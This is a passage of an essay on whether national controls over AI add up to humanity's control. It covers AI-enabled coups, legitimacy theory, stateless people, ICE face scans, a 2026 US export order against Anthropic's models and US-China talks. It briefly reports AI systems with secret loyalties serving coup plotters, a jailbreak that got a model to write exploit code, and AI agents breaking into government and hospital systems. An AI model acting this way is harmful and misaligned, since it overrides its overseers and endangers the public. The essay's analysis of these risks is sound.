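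Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a faster route, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize power. They have in mind systems better than the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. They identify three things that would make a coup more likely:

- AI systems might replace officials and soldiers and be loyal only to the person in charge.
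- Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public.
- A few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

In August 1991, a group that included the heads of the Soviet army and the KGB attempted a coup. An elite unit refused their order to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A force of machines that obeyed only the plotters would have carried out the order.

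This is a forecast about systems with particular abilities and owners, and nobody has observed such a coup. Still, it shows that the phrase "the state controls its AI" is ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup, along with military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A president with sole command of a country's AI would fully meet the summation claim's condition, and would also be well placed to cancel the next election. Dividing control among courts, the legislature and several agencies would make a coup harder, but it would also make it less clear that "the state" had a single will about AI.

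### Self-determination and decent peoples

The philosopher Michael Walzer would object to outsiders deciding whether a government speaks for its people. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), he argues that foreigners should normally presume a certain "fit" between a community and its government, even if the government isn't democratic. People have a right to develop their own institutions, including ones a liberal would dislike. The presumption fails in extreme cases, such as massacre or enslavement.

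Walzer imagines that a revolution in Algeria produces a repressive religious regime with deep roots in the country's culture, and that the Swedish government has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if added to their water. He thinks using the chemical would be wrong, because Algerians would lose a political and religious life that was theirs. An AI version of this case would be a foreign chatbot that gradually talks a whole population out of its traditions.

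This is a strong argument against interference, and it gives foreigners a reason to deal with governments they wouldn't choose to live under. But Walzer allows that citizens may still judge their government illegitimate, and are free to rebel, even when foreigners should respect it. His argument is therefore about how outsiders should treat a state's consent, and doesn't show that the people gave that consent or that they control what the state does with AI.

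AI may also make the presumption of fit less reliable. If people put up with a government they could overthrow, that is some evidence that it suits them. Their silence would be much weaker evidence if the government could identify every protester before a demonstration began. Even then, Walzer's followers could reasonably worry that a world authority strong enough to remove bad governments might become a tyranny with nobody outside it.

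John Rawls challenges the first premise more directly. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that liberal societies should treat some undemocratic ones, which he calls decent peoples, as equals. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country in which only Muslims can hold the highest offices. It doesn't attack its neighbours, and it respects basic human rights. It also has a "decent consultation hierarchy", in which every person belongs to a group that the government must consult. People may dissent, and officials must take their dissent seriously and give reasons for their answer.

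The people of Kazanistan can question their government but can't vote it out. If Rawls is right, the first premise sets too high a standard for accountability, and Kazanistan's consent to an AI treaty deserves roughly as much respect as a democracy's. Lowering the standard seems reasonable, because a government that had to explain its AI policy to every major group in the country, and sometimes changed it as a result, would give people real influence, though less than if they could also remove it.

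Few existing autocracies qualify under the amendment. China sentenced the journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison in 2025, not long after she had finished an earlier sentence, and Freedom House gives the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom, so it falls far short of a duty to answer dissent. Even for Rawls, respecting human rights isn't enough. He uses the term "benevolent absolutism" for governments that respect those rights but deny people a meaningful part in political decisions, and he doesn't regard societies under such governments as well-ordered.

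### What high trust shows

A defender of unelected governments can point out that many of them seem popular. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), by Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jessie Turiel, reports on eight rounds of interviews with more than 31,000 people in China between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 percent, a level few elected governments come near. People's views of government also tended to follow real changes in their lives, such as better public services, so it is hard to dismiss their answers as mere fear or propaganda.

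People may still hide their opinions in surveys. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) with a list experiment. In this method, researchers give one group of people a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. Another group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal their own view.

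When Carter and colleagues asked directly, over 90 percent expressed support. In their list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent, and they regard even this as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the method to protect them. No survey technique can solve the further problem of censorship, because people can't object to AI policies they have never heard criticised.

Even the lower estimates suggest that the Chinese government may have the support of at least half its people, which is more than some elected governments have. A defender of the summation claim can fairly say that many people under autocracies don't feel that anyone has taken control away from them. But supporting a government doesn't give people a way to change its decisions about AI, and other people's support gives no control to the 30 to 50 percent who didn't express support even when the survey method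 protected them.

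## People with no state, or none that represents them

A Chinese citizen can't vote out her government, but she still belongs to a state that has to let her into the country and can speak up for her abroad. Tens of millions of people have no such state. The sum of national controls over AI leaves these people out, even if every government in it is a perfect democracy.

People go missing in several ways:

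- Stateless people have no nationality, so no state owes them a vote or a passport.
- Refugees usually have a nationality, but they have fled the state that gave it to them and can rarely vote where they now live. Asylum seekers, who are waiting for a decision on their claim to protection, are in much the same position. Many long-term foreign residents also have no vote.
- People in occupied or non-self-governing territories often live under a national government that they can't elect.
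- Taiwan's people elect their own government, but it has no seat at the United Nations.
- Most members of Indigenous peoples are citizens with votes, yet many never agreed that the state could speak for them as a people.

### Counting each person once

The UN Refugee Agency's (UNHCR) *Global Trends* (2026) estimates that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025. About 1.8 million of them were Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, and 1.2 million of these were refugees in Bangladesh. There were 41.6 million refugees in all, including 6 million Palestinians registered with a separate agency, UNRWA. Another 9 million people were waiting for an asylum decision.

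The statelessness figure is too low. It uses data from 100 countries, and the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview* notes that about half of all countries report nothing, including many with large stateless populations. Others report only some of the stateless people they know about. The numbers can also be uncertain, as in India, where UNHCR reports 22,700 stateless Rohingya and 360info, a site where academics write about public affairs, gives about 45,000. 360info also reports an Indian government claim of 1.7 million, which it considers grossly exaggerated.

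Adding the three UNHCR totals would count some people twice, because about 1.6 million stateless people have also fled their homes. About 225,000 of them are Rohingya still inside Myanmar, who don't count as refugees. The other roughly 1.4 million are in both the stateless and refugee figures, so the sum should include only 3.1 million of the stateless.

The UN also lists 17 non-self-governing territories, with just under 2 million inhabitants in total. The largest is Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls and claims, while the Polisario Front seeks its independence. About 5.5 million Palestinians live in the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and Gaza. The International Court of Justice regards these territories as occupied by Israel, which disputes this. UNRWA already counts about 2.5 million of these Palestinians as refugees, which leaves 3 million to add to the total.

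| Group | People (millions) | Added to the total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Asylum seekers | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Stateless people | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Non-self-governing territories | just under 2 | 2.0 |
| Subtotal | | 58.7 |
| Taiwan | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Total | | 82.0 |

The total, about 1 percent of humanity, is only a rough guide. It includes some people who have a vote, such as French citizens in New Caledonia and around 2 million Palestinian refugees who are citizens of Jordan. It leaves out unregistered stateless people and the inhabitants of Russian-occupied Ukraine, for whom there is no reliable count.

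Adding long-term foreign residents would change the total most. The UN estimated that there were 304 million international migrants in 2024, but this includes refugees and people who have become citizens of their new country. If half of the 304 million had no vote where they lived, the total would rise by about 100 million, after subtracting the refugees and asylum seekers already in the table. In the United Arab Emirates, which is building one of the world's largest AI data centre campuses, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners.

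The UN estimates that there are about 476 million Indigenous people. They aren't in the table because their complaint is different. A parliament might approve a data centre on land that an Indigenous people claims, even though nearly all of that people oppose it. They could vote and were outvoted, but they may never have accepted the parliament's right to decide.

### Taiwan's place in the sum

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and the government in Taipei rejects that claim. Beijing has held China's seat at the UN since 1971, under a resolution that doesn't mention Taiwan. Governments disagree about whether the resolution settled the island's status.

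Adding up the members of the UN either leaves out Taiwan's people or counts them under Beijing, which doesn't govern them. Taiwan is included if one instead adds up the governments that actually control a territory. This second method fits the summation claim better because the claim is about control, and using it takes no position on sovereignty.

But counting Taiwan's controls in the sum doesn't give Taiwan a part in decisions that states make together. This is a serious gap for AI because TSMC, the dominant maker of AI chips, produces most of them on the island. In June 2025 Taiwan's government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to a list of buyers to which Taiwanese firms need a permit to export certain technology. A treaty on AI chips that only UN members could join would therefore depend on Taiwan's government, which couldn't sign it.

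Exclusion can also delay help. Taiwan reported its first SARS cases in March 2003, and the World Health Organization took about seven weeks to send experts. American experts had arrived within days, so a friendly state can fill some of the gap if it chooses to.

The World Trade Organization admits any customs territory with full autonomy over its trade policy, whether or not it is recognized as a state, and Taiwan joined on this basis in 2002. An AI body could likewise admit any government with full autonomy over its own AI rules, although Beijing would probably have to accept the arrangement, as it did with the WTO.

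### Having no state and being outvoted

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the classic account of what stateless people lack in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She had been stateless herself for more than a decade after fleeing Nazi Germany. Declarations of human rights said that people have these rights whatever their government does, but when millions of Europeans lost their nationality after the First World War, no authority would guarantee their rights. People had long pictured humanity as a family of nations, and anyone expelled from one nation turned out to be expelled from the family. The summation claim relies on a similar picture, since it includes people only through their states.

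Arendt concluded that people need a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to an organised community that judges them by what they do and say. A stateless person in a camp might be well fed and free to speak his mind, but his food was charity, since no law obliged any country to feed him, and his opinions had no effect. During the Second World War, stateless people were worse off than enemy aliens, whose governments still gave them some protection through international agreements.

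Suppose country B votes to let an AI system check the identity of everyone who visits a hospital. Ana, a citizen, votes against it and loses. Her neighbour Karim is stateless and cannot vote. The system wrongly rejects them both. Ana can show her passport, complain to her member of parliament and campaign to reverse the vote. Karim has no passport and no member of parliament, and if B deports him, no other country has to take him in. Ana's side would have won with more votes, but the result would have been the same whatever B's stateless residents wanted.

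Stateless people have more legal protection now than when Arendt wrote. Most rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, belong to everyone within a state's territory and jurisdiction, and courts sometimes enforce them. But the covenant gives the right to vote only to citizens, so it does not answer this part of her argument.

The philosopher Jacques Rancière objected that Arendt draws too sharp a line between citizens, who have a political life, and people who have none. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Hannah Arendt* (2019), he thought this division made it impossible for excluded people to claim the right to have rights. He has a point, because stateless people do organise and protest, and they sometimes win. But they usually win by persuading voters, who are free to ignore them.

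Arendt thought that humanity itself should guarantee everyone's membership, but she wasn't sure it could, because international law worked through agreements between sovereign states, with no authority above them. She didn't trust a world government either, because a highly organised humanity might one day decide by majority vote to get rid of some of its members. Even a decision about AI that humanity made together could therefore be terrible for a minority.

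### Face scans and accent tests

In the United States, AI already helps decide whether people without a vote may stay. Around June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face or scans their fingerprints, and the app looks for a match in government databases. A lawsuit alleges that agents have used it in the field more than 100,000 times, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

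The stated purpose of ICE's facial recognition app is to identify foreigners whom the government can deport. Reason's *Don't Want ICE to Scan Your Face* (2025) reports that agents may scan anyone they encounter, because they can't tell in advance who is a citizen. According to an official document reported in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, ICE doesn't let people refuse, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years. American citizens can, however, refuse the face scans that border officials use to check travellers.

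According to FedScoop, the government's own inventory lists the app as high-impact and already in use, although ICE had not finished assessing its effects or working out how to monitor it. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring such systems up to minimum standards or stop using them. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, a coalition complained that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. In June 2026 the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* recorded a report that ICE planned to give local police a facial recognition app too.

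Neither citizens nor foreigners can refuse a scan, but citizens can vote against the officials responsible. The 3.7 million people waiting for an asylum decision in the United States at the end of 2025 can't vote, and a wrong match could harm them far more than it would a citizen. The number of scans doesn't show how many of the people scanned were foreigners, let alone stateless.

A project in India targets stateless people more directly. The state of Maharashtra is working with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay on an AI tool to identify Rohingya and suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh by their speech. Gupta (2026) reported in January that the tool was still in development, in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*. Police would use it for initial screening, and the state's chief minister put its reliability at about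 60 percent.

Suppose this means that the tool classifies six speakers in ten correctly, and that 50 of every 1,000 people tested belong to the groups it is meant to detect. It would flag 30 of those 50, along with 380 of the other 950, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. According to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms*, speech is a fundamentally flawed test because people in the region share a linguistic heritage. Tech Policy Press' *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities* reports that Germany has used dialect recognition in asylum cases since 2017, but that several other EU countries and Turkey tried the technology and decided it wasn't mature enough.

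An Indian citizen whom the tool wrongly flagged could at least look for documents to prove their citizenship, but a Rohingya refugee has no citizenship to prove. In May 2025, India pushed 100 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh, according to 360info.

### Whether 1 percent matters

A sum that covers 99 percent of people would be close enough if the summation claim said only that national controls give most people a say. The billions who live under unaccountable governments would then be a much bigger problem for the claim than the missing 1 percent.

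Each person is owed an equal say, and including everyone else doesn't compensate those left out. They also often have the most at stake, since states use AI to decide whether to admit, detain or deport them. Taiwan's importance has little to do with the size of its population.

### Who could speak for them

Perhaps the country where people live can represent them even if they can't vote. This is proxy representation, in which someone acts for people without being chosen by them. British ministers argued this way in the 1760s, when they claimed that Parliament represented the American colonists just as it represented the people of Manchester, who elected no members either. Edmund Burke later defended such "virtual" representation where the representatives share the interests and feelings of the people they act for, but he thought it couldn't last without some actual representation to support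 it.

Burke's condition works well as a test for AI. If B's government keeps a dangerous model off the market, it protects Karim as well as Ana, because a fraudster could use it to rob either of them. Citizens are reasonable proxies for their stateless neighbours on a question like this, but poor ones on whether to use AI to find people to deport, since many citizens want the deportations.

Giving stateless people citizenship would remove the need for a proxy to represent them. Thailand gave nationality to 19,200 stateless people in 2025 and permanent residence to about 87,700 more. Worldwide, only 46,100 people gained a nationality or had one confirmed that year. At that rate, it would take about 97 years to reach everyone in the official count of stateless people, even if nobody else became stateless.

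The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is another possible proxy. It knows these people's circumstances better than most governments do, and it listens to some of them. Its digital feedback service in Bangladesh handled 365,000 queries in 2025 and resolved 97 percent of them within its own standards, according to UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026). But refugees can't dismiss UNHCR's leaders, and the agency can't vote on a treaty for them.

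UNHCR also depends heavily on its donors. In 2025 it had enough money for only 37 percent of the needs it had identified, and 44 percent of its funding came with tight restrictions on its use. By January 2026 it had cut more than a third of its workforce. The agency also runs identification systems, including biometric registration of refugees in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Sudan. Refugees who objected to such a system would be represented by the agency that runs it.

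The most general reply is that no institution represents everyone, which is a good reason not to reject national control merely because it is imperfect. A treaty body made up only of states would also leave out many of the people national control leaves out. Children and future people are a harder case, since they can't vote anywhere and AI decisions will affect them for longest.

Some gaps in representation are easier to close than others, because stateless adults and officials from Taipei can attend meetings, while unborn people can't. The International Labour Organization already gives votes to delegates of workers and employers as well as governments, which shows that an international body can seat people who don't speak for a state.

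## Decisions by leading AI states that bind everyone else

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in the world. A French citizen, for example, had no say in the order, even though she could vote in France and had a government to represent her abroad.

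### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

The US order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

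The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials gave no specific details of their concern in the letter, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted the order lifted, so its results need independent confirmation. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, agreed that Fable's safeguards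 were extraordinarily strong.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he did not explain why the government had reached a different conclusion from Anthropic. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a White House official called the controls a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

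#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require licences for exports that might help foreign military intelligence.

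*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that both are a strained fit. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, giving technology to a foreigner in the United States is an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends questions and receives answers, but never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

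The department's best reply is probably that a rival could use distillation, which means asking a model a massive number of questions and training its own model on the answers. If distillation can copy much of what a model does, access to the model can be nearly as valuable as the technology itself. But the essay points out that the rules don't treat a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

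#### Who was consulted

Kessler told the committee that no other department had carried out a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two members of Congress from each main party asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the 2018 law's process for consultation and public notice, what evidence it had, and who could decide to restore access.

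Foreign governments seem to have had no part in the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but there is no sign that anyone consulted it about withdrawing the model. The European Commission said afterwards that it was assessing the practical impact, which suggests it had no warning.

#### The terms of return

On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also promised American officials earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to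 national security.

Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless requests, so a programmer in Lisbon who regained access got a slightly different product, on terms that Anthropic had negotiated with US officials. Many foreign organisations still could not use Mythos, because Anthropic was discussing wider access with the US government.

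### How foreign governments and companies reacted

The Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. He called the order further illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, according to the news site The Decoder. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for AI sovereignty from politicians who agree on little else: the French centrist Gabriel Attal, his far-right rival Jordan Bardella, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. In *Mythos Export Controls?*, Kim (2026) reports similar alarm among American allies that had relied heavily on the United States for AI.

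Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Even after it did, a manager at the software security company Black Duck said security leaders were wary of depending on models that could be launched and then withdrawn worldwide. But an executive at the security company Abnormal AI thought that giving Mythos first to vetted American organisations was the right approach. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes both.

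A second IAPP article disputes that the order was a weapon against Europe, since the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan. It suggests that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool immediately available, which happened to be about foreigners. This is a plausible account of their motives, but the effects were equal only until 26 June, when some American organisations regained access to Mythos and foreign ones did not.

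The order also shows how little control a regulator has over supply. France can ban Fable on its territory, but it can't keep Fable running there. Every state in the summation claim can ban AI within its borders, but only the developer's state can stop a willing developer from supplying other countries.

### Who can vote on such decisions

About 245 million people were eligible to vote in the American presidential election of 2024, according to the University of Florida's Election Lab. The world's population is about 8.3 billion, so the share of humanity entitled to vote in the United States is:

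245 million ÷ 8,300 million ≈ 3 percent

Most countries set the voting age at 18, so one could instead compare the American electorate with the world's roughly 5.9 billion adults, of whom it makes up just over 4 percent. The 77 million people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 are less than 1 percent of the world's population.

Officials made the June order privately and without a vote in Congress, so American voters had no direct say in it either. But Americans who disliked it could vote against the president's party in the midterm elections five months later, while French users could only complain to their own government, which could then complain to Washington.

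### Four kinds of binding decision

The leading AI states can make decisions for everyone else in at least four ways:

- They can deny outsiders access to a model or to the chips needed to build one.
- They can allow a developer to release a model that nobody can recall.
- They can set the pace at which AI develops.
- They can settle terms with each other that affect third countries.

Denying access is the easiest of these decisions to reverse. The June controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic could restore access within a day of their removal. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, is permanent.

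The June case involved both kinds of decision. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models for anyone to download, and the Chinese government permits or at least tolerates this. If Anthropic's tests are right, the US government spent more than two weeks keeping foreigners from a capability that Moonshot had already made available to them, so the limits that applied worldwide were in effect China's.

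Setting the pace is less visible because it usually involves no order. If the US government lets its developers race, their speed determines how fast banks, schools and foreign parliaments have to adapt. Australia, for example, plans to legislate in 2027 in response to a June 2026 incident, and developers will have released many new models by then. A government that could slow development, and has considered it, is still making a decision when it declines to. At his September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had urged safeguards.

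Two leaders may also have little selfish reason to slow down, as in the ten-state example.

### What Washington and Beijing have settled

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue about the technology's risks. The White House account uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November.

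The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims of the US-China dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He also presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings between rivals whose interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

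Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These standards differ, because a drone that chose and destroyed a single truck without human approval would violate the first but perhaps not the second. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him stating both.

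The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. The accounts describe a conversation between two presidents, so it is unclear whether any exchange about testing methods has begun.

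An agreement of this kind could make everyone safer. If it prevented an accidental war between the United States and China, people in Kenya would benefit as much as people in Ohio. But the two countries have about 21 percent of the world's population, and the rest of the world had no part in deciding what counts as a major military action or a serious incident.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the planned US-China channel might cover an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Under that rule, the channel would cover an OpenAI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's website but not the one that opened Australian government files. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before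 one warns the other.

Rivalry between two powers can also bind third countries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require licences, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. More than 600 million people live in these five countries, about two and a half times the number of eligible American voters. A Brazilian company that has never had a Chinese customer may now have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in São Paulo doesn't need.

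### How a harmless decision can dominate

The June order did little damage to most people. They had had Fable for only three days, could still use Anthropic's older models, and got Fable back before the end of the first week of July. This might suggest that the order took away little of their control over AI.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. You are dominated if someone has the power to interfere in your choices at will, whether or not they use it. Even the slave of a kind master is dominated, because the slave can do as he likes only with the master's permission.

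Someone can interfere with you without dominating you. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and tell him to return it only with a day's notice. If he refuses you a drink tonight, he interferes, but on your terms. A neighbour who took the key without asking would dominate you, even if he always returned it when you wanted a drink. For Pettit, domination therefore depends on who controls the power to interfere. The June order was more like the neighbour taking the key, because France and the United States had not agreed on rules for recalling unsafe models that required notice, evidence and an independent judge. Under such rules, an 18-day suspension could have resembled the friend's refusal.

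Pettit extended this idea to relations between countries in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). He argues that peoples with representative governments should arrange matters so that none is dominated by another state, a multinational company or an international body. *Just Freedom* (2014) offers a practical standard, the straight talk test, under which peoples are free in relation to each other if they can speak frankly, without needing to flatter or defer. Suppose Denmark's hospitals came to depend on an American AI model. A Danish minister who wanted to reject American claims to Greenland would have to consider whether Washington might cut off their access. If she softened her words for that reason, the United States would have influenced Danish policy without issuing an order.

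Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was warning American developers, but their foreign customers' access to the models depends on the bureau not using those tools.

Lifting the controls didn't end the domination, because it returned to Anthropic the everyday decisions about where to sell its models and who may use Mythos. According to ITPro, the company later reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests. The institute tests models only by invitation and can't control whether it is invited again.

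#### Objections to Pettit's account

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a power to interfere reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On their view, if there is a one in a thousand chance that Washington will cut off a particular hospital's access to AI this year, the hospital has lost very little freedom. Pettit replies that this view implies people could free themselves by flattery. A slave who charms his master is less likely to be beaten but is still a slave, and a government that praised the American president to keep its access to AI would be in a similar position.

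A low likelihood of a cut-off doesn't give a country any control over the decision to cut it off. A health minister might find this too abstract, because her hospitals need a working model this year, whoever controls it. She has a point about what to buy, and the likelihood of a cut-off should affect how much a country spends on alternatives.

Another difficulty is that refusing to sell something isn't normally interference, so a baker who closes his shop doesn't dominate his customers. Pettit allows for exceptions, such as a pharmacist who demands an extortionate price for a medicine that a patient urgently needs. The comparison suggests that the United States dominates foreigners less when it keeps a new model at home than when it can withdraw one that their hospitals and banks already rely on. Domination of this kind will therefore grow as countries rely on foreign models for more of their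 essential services.

Pettit's ideal also applies most directly to peoples whose governments represent them. Protecting a dictatorship from American pressure may make its ruler freer without giving its people any more control over AI.

### Three replies

Outsiders may have more power than the June case suggests. They can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some outsiders make things that AI developers need, and all of them can refuse those developers' products. The table shows how far each option helps against each kind of decision.

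| Decision | Open-weight models | Leverage over chips | Refusing the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying access | Helps, after a delay | Helps a few countries | Reduces dependence, at a cost |
| Irreversible release | Makes the problem worse | Helps only before training | Doesn't help |
| Setting the pace | Helps very little | Can slow development | Helps only if many large buyers refuse |
| Terms between two powers | Doesn't help | May win a few countries a hearing | Doesn't help |

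#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so someone who loses access to the best closed model can expect to download a comparable one fairly soon, and no government can switch off that copy. This is a good remedy for a long denial of access but less useful in a short one, such as the June controls, which ended long before four months had passed.

Four months is a long time for some purposes. Attackers can now exploit a newly discovered software flaw within hours, so a bank whose defences are four months behind may be in serious trouble. The delay may be longer than average for particular skills, and most countries lack the chips needed to run a large model.

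The lag depends on decisions in the leading states. A paper on the website of France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories almost certainly used distillation to catch up with American models. If American companies blocked distillation, the lag might grow. Beijing could also stop Chinese developers from publishing new weights, though it couldn't recall those already published.

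Open-weight models make irreversible release a bigger problem. If one state holds back a dangerous capability and a developer elsewhere releases it in an open-weight model four months later, the first state has delayed its spread by only four months. Open-weight models also give outsiders little influence over the pace of development, because a follower that stays four months behind the leader moves at the leader's speed.

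#### Countries that supply the chip industry

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, South Korean companies supply most of their high-speed memory, and Japanese companies make many of the necessary chemicals. Any of these countries could slow American AI development by withholding exports, so this is the strongest of the three replies on pace. They could also threaten to do so if Washington denied them access to a model.

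The threat is costly to carry out, because these companies earn much of their income from American customers. The United States also has leverage. It has pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. After the June order, European politicians called for sovereign technology, which takes years to build. No government is known to have threatened to withhold chipmaking machines.

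China used its leverage more openly in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. China and the United States then agreed a trade truce, which they have since extended to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This suggests that a supplier can get a leading AI state to negotiate, but China was negotiating on its own behalf.

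The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have this kind of leverage, but together they have only about 216 million inhabitants, less than 3 percent of humanity. None of them could recall a model once its weights were public.

#### Refusing the product

A country that never adopts an American model can't lose access to it, so refusal gives some protection. It works best where several suppliers offer similar products, because a customer who can easily switch depends less on any one of them. Large buyers such as the EU might influence the pace of development by refusing products they consider unsafe, since developers need the revenue. A small country that refuses a model has no such influence and gives up whatever the model could have done for its clinics and schools.

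Refusing to use AI does not protect against other people's use of it. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot can still lose her savings to a fraudster who uses one, and OpenAI's agent could open files on the Medicare site whether or not Services Australia was a customer.

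## Whether duties to foreigners and agreements between states can repair the sum

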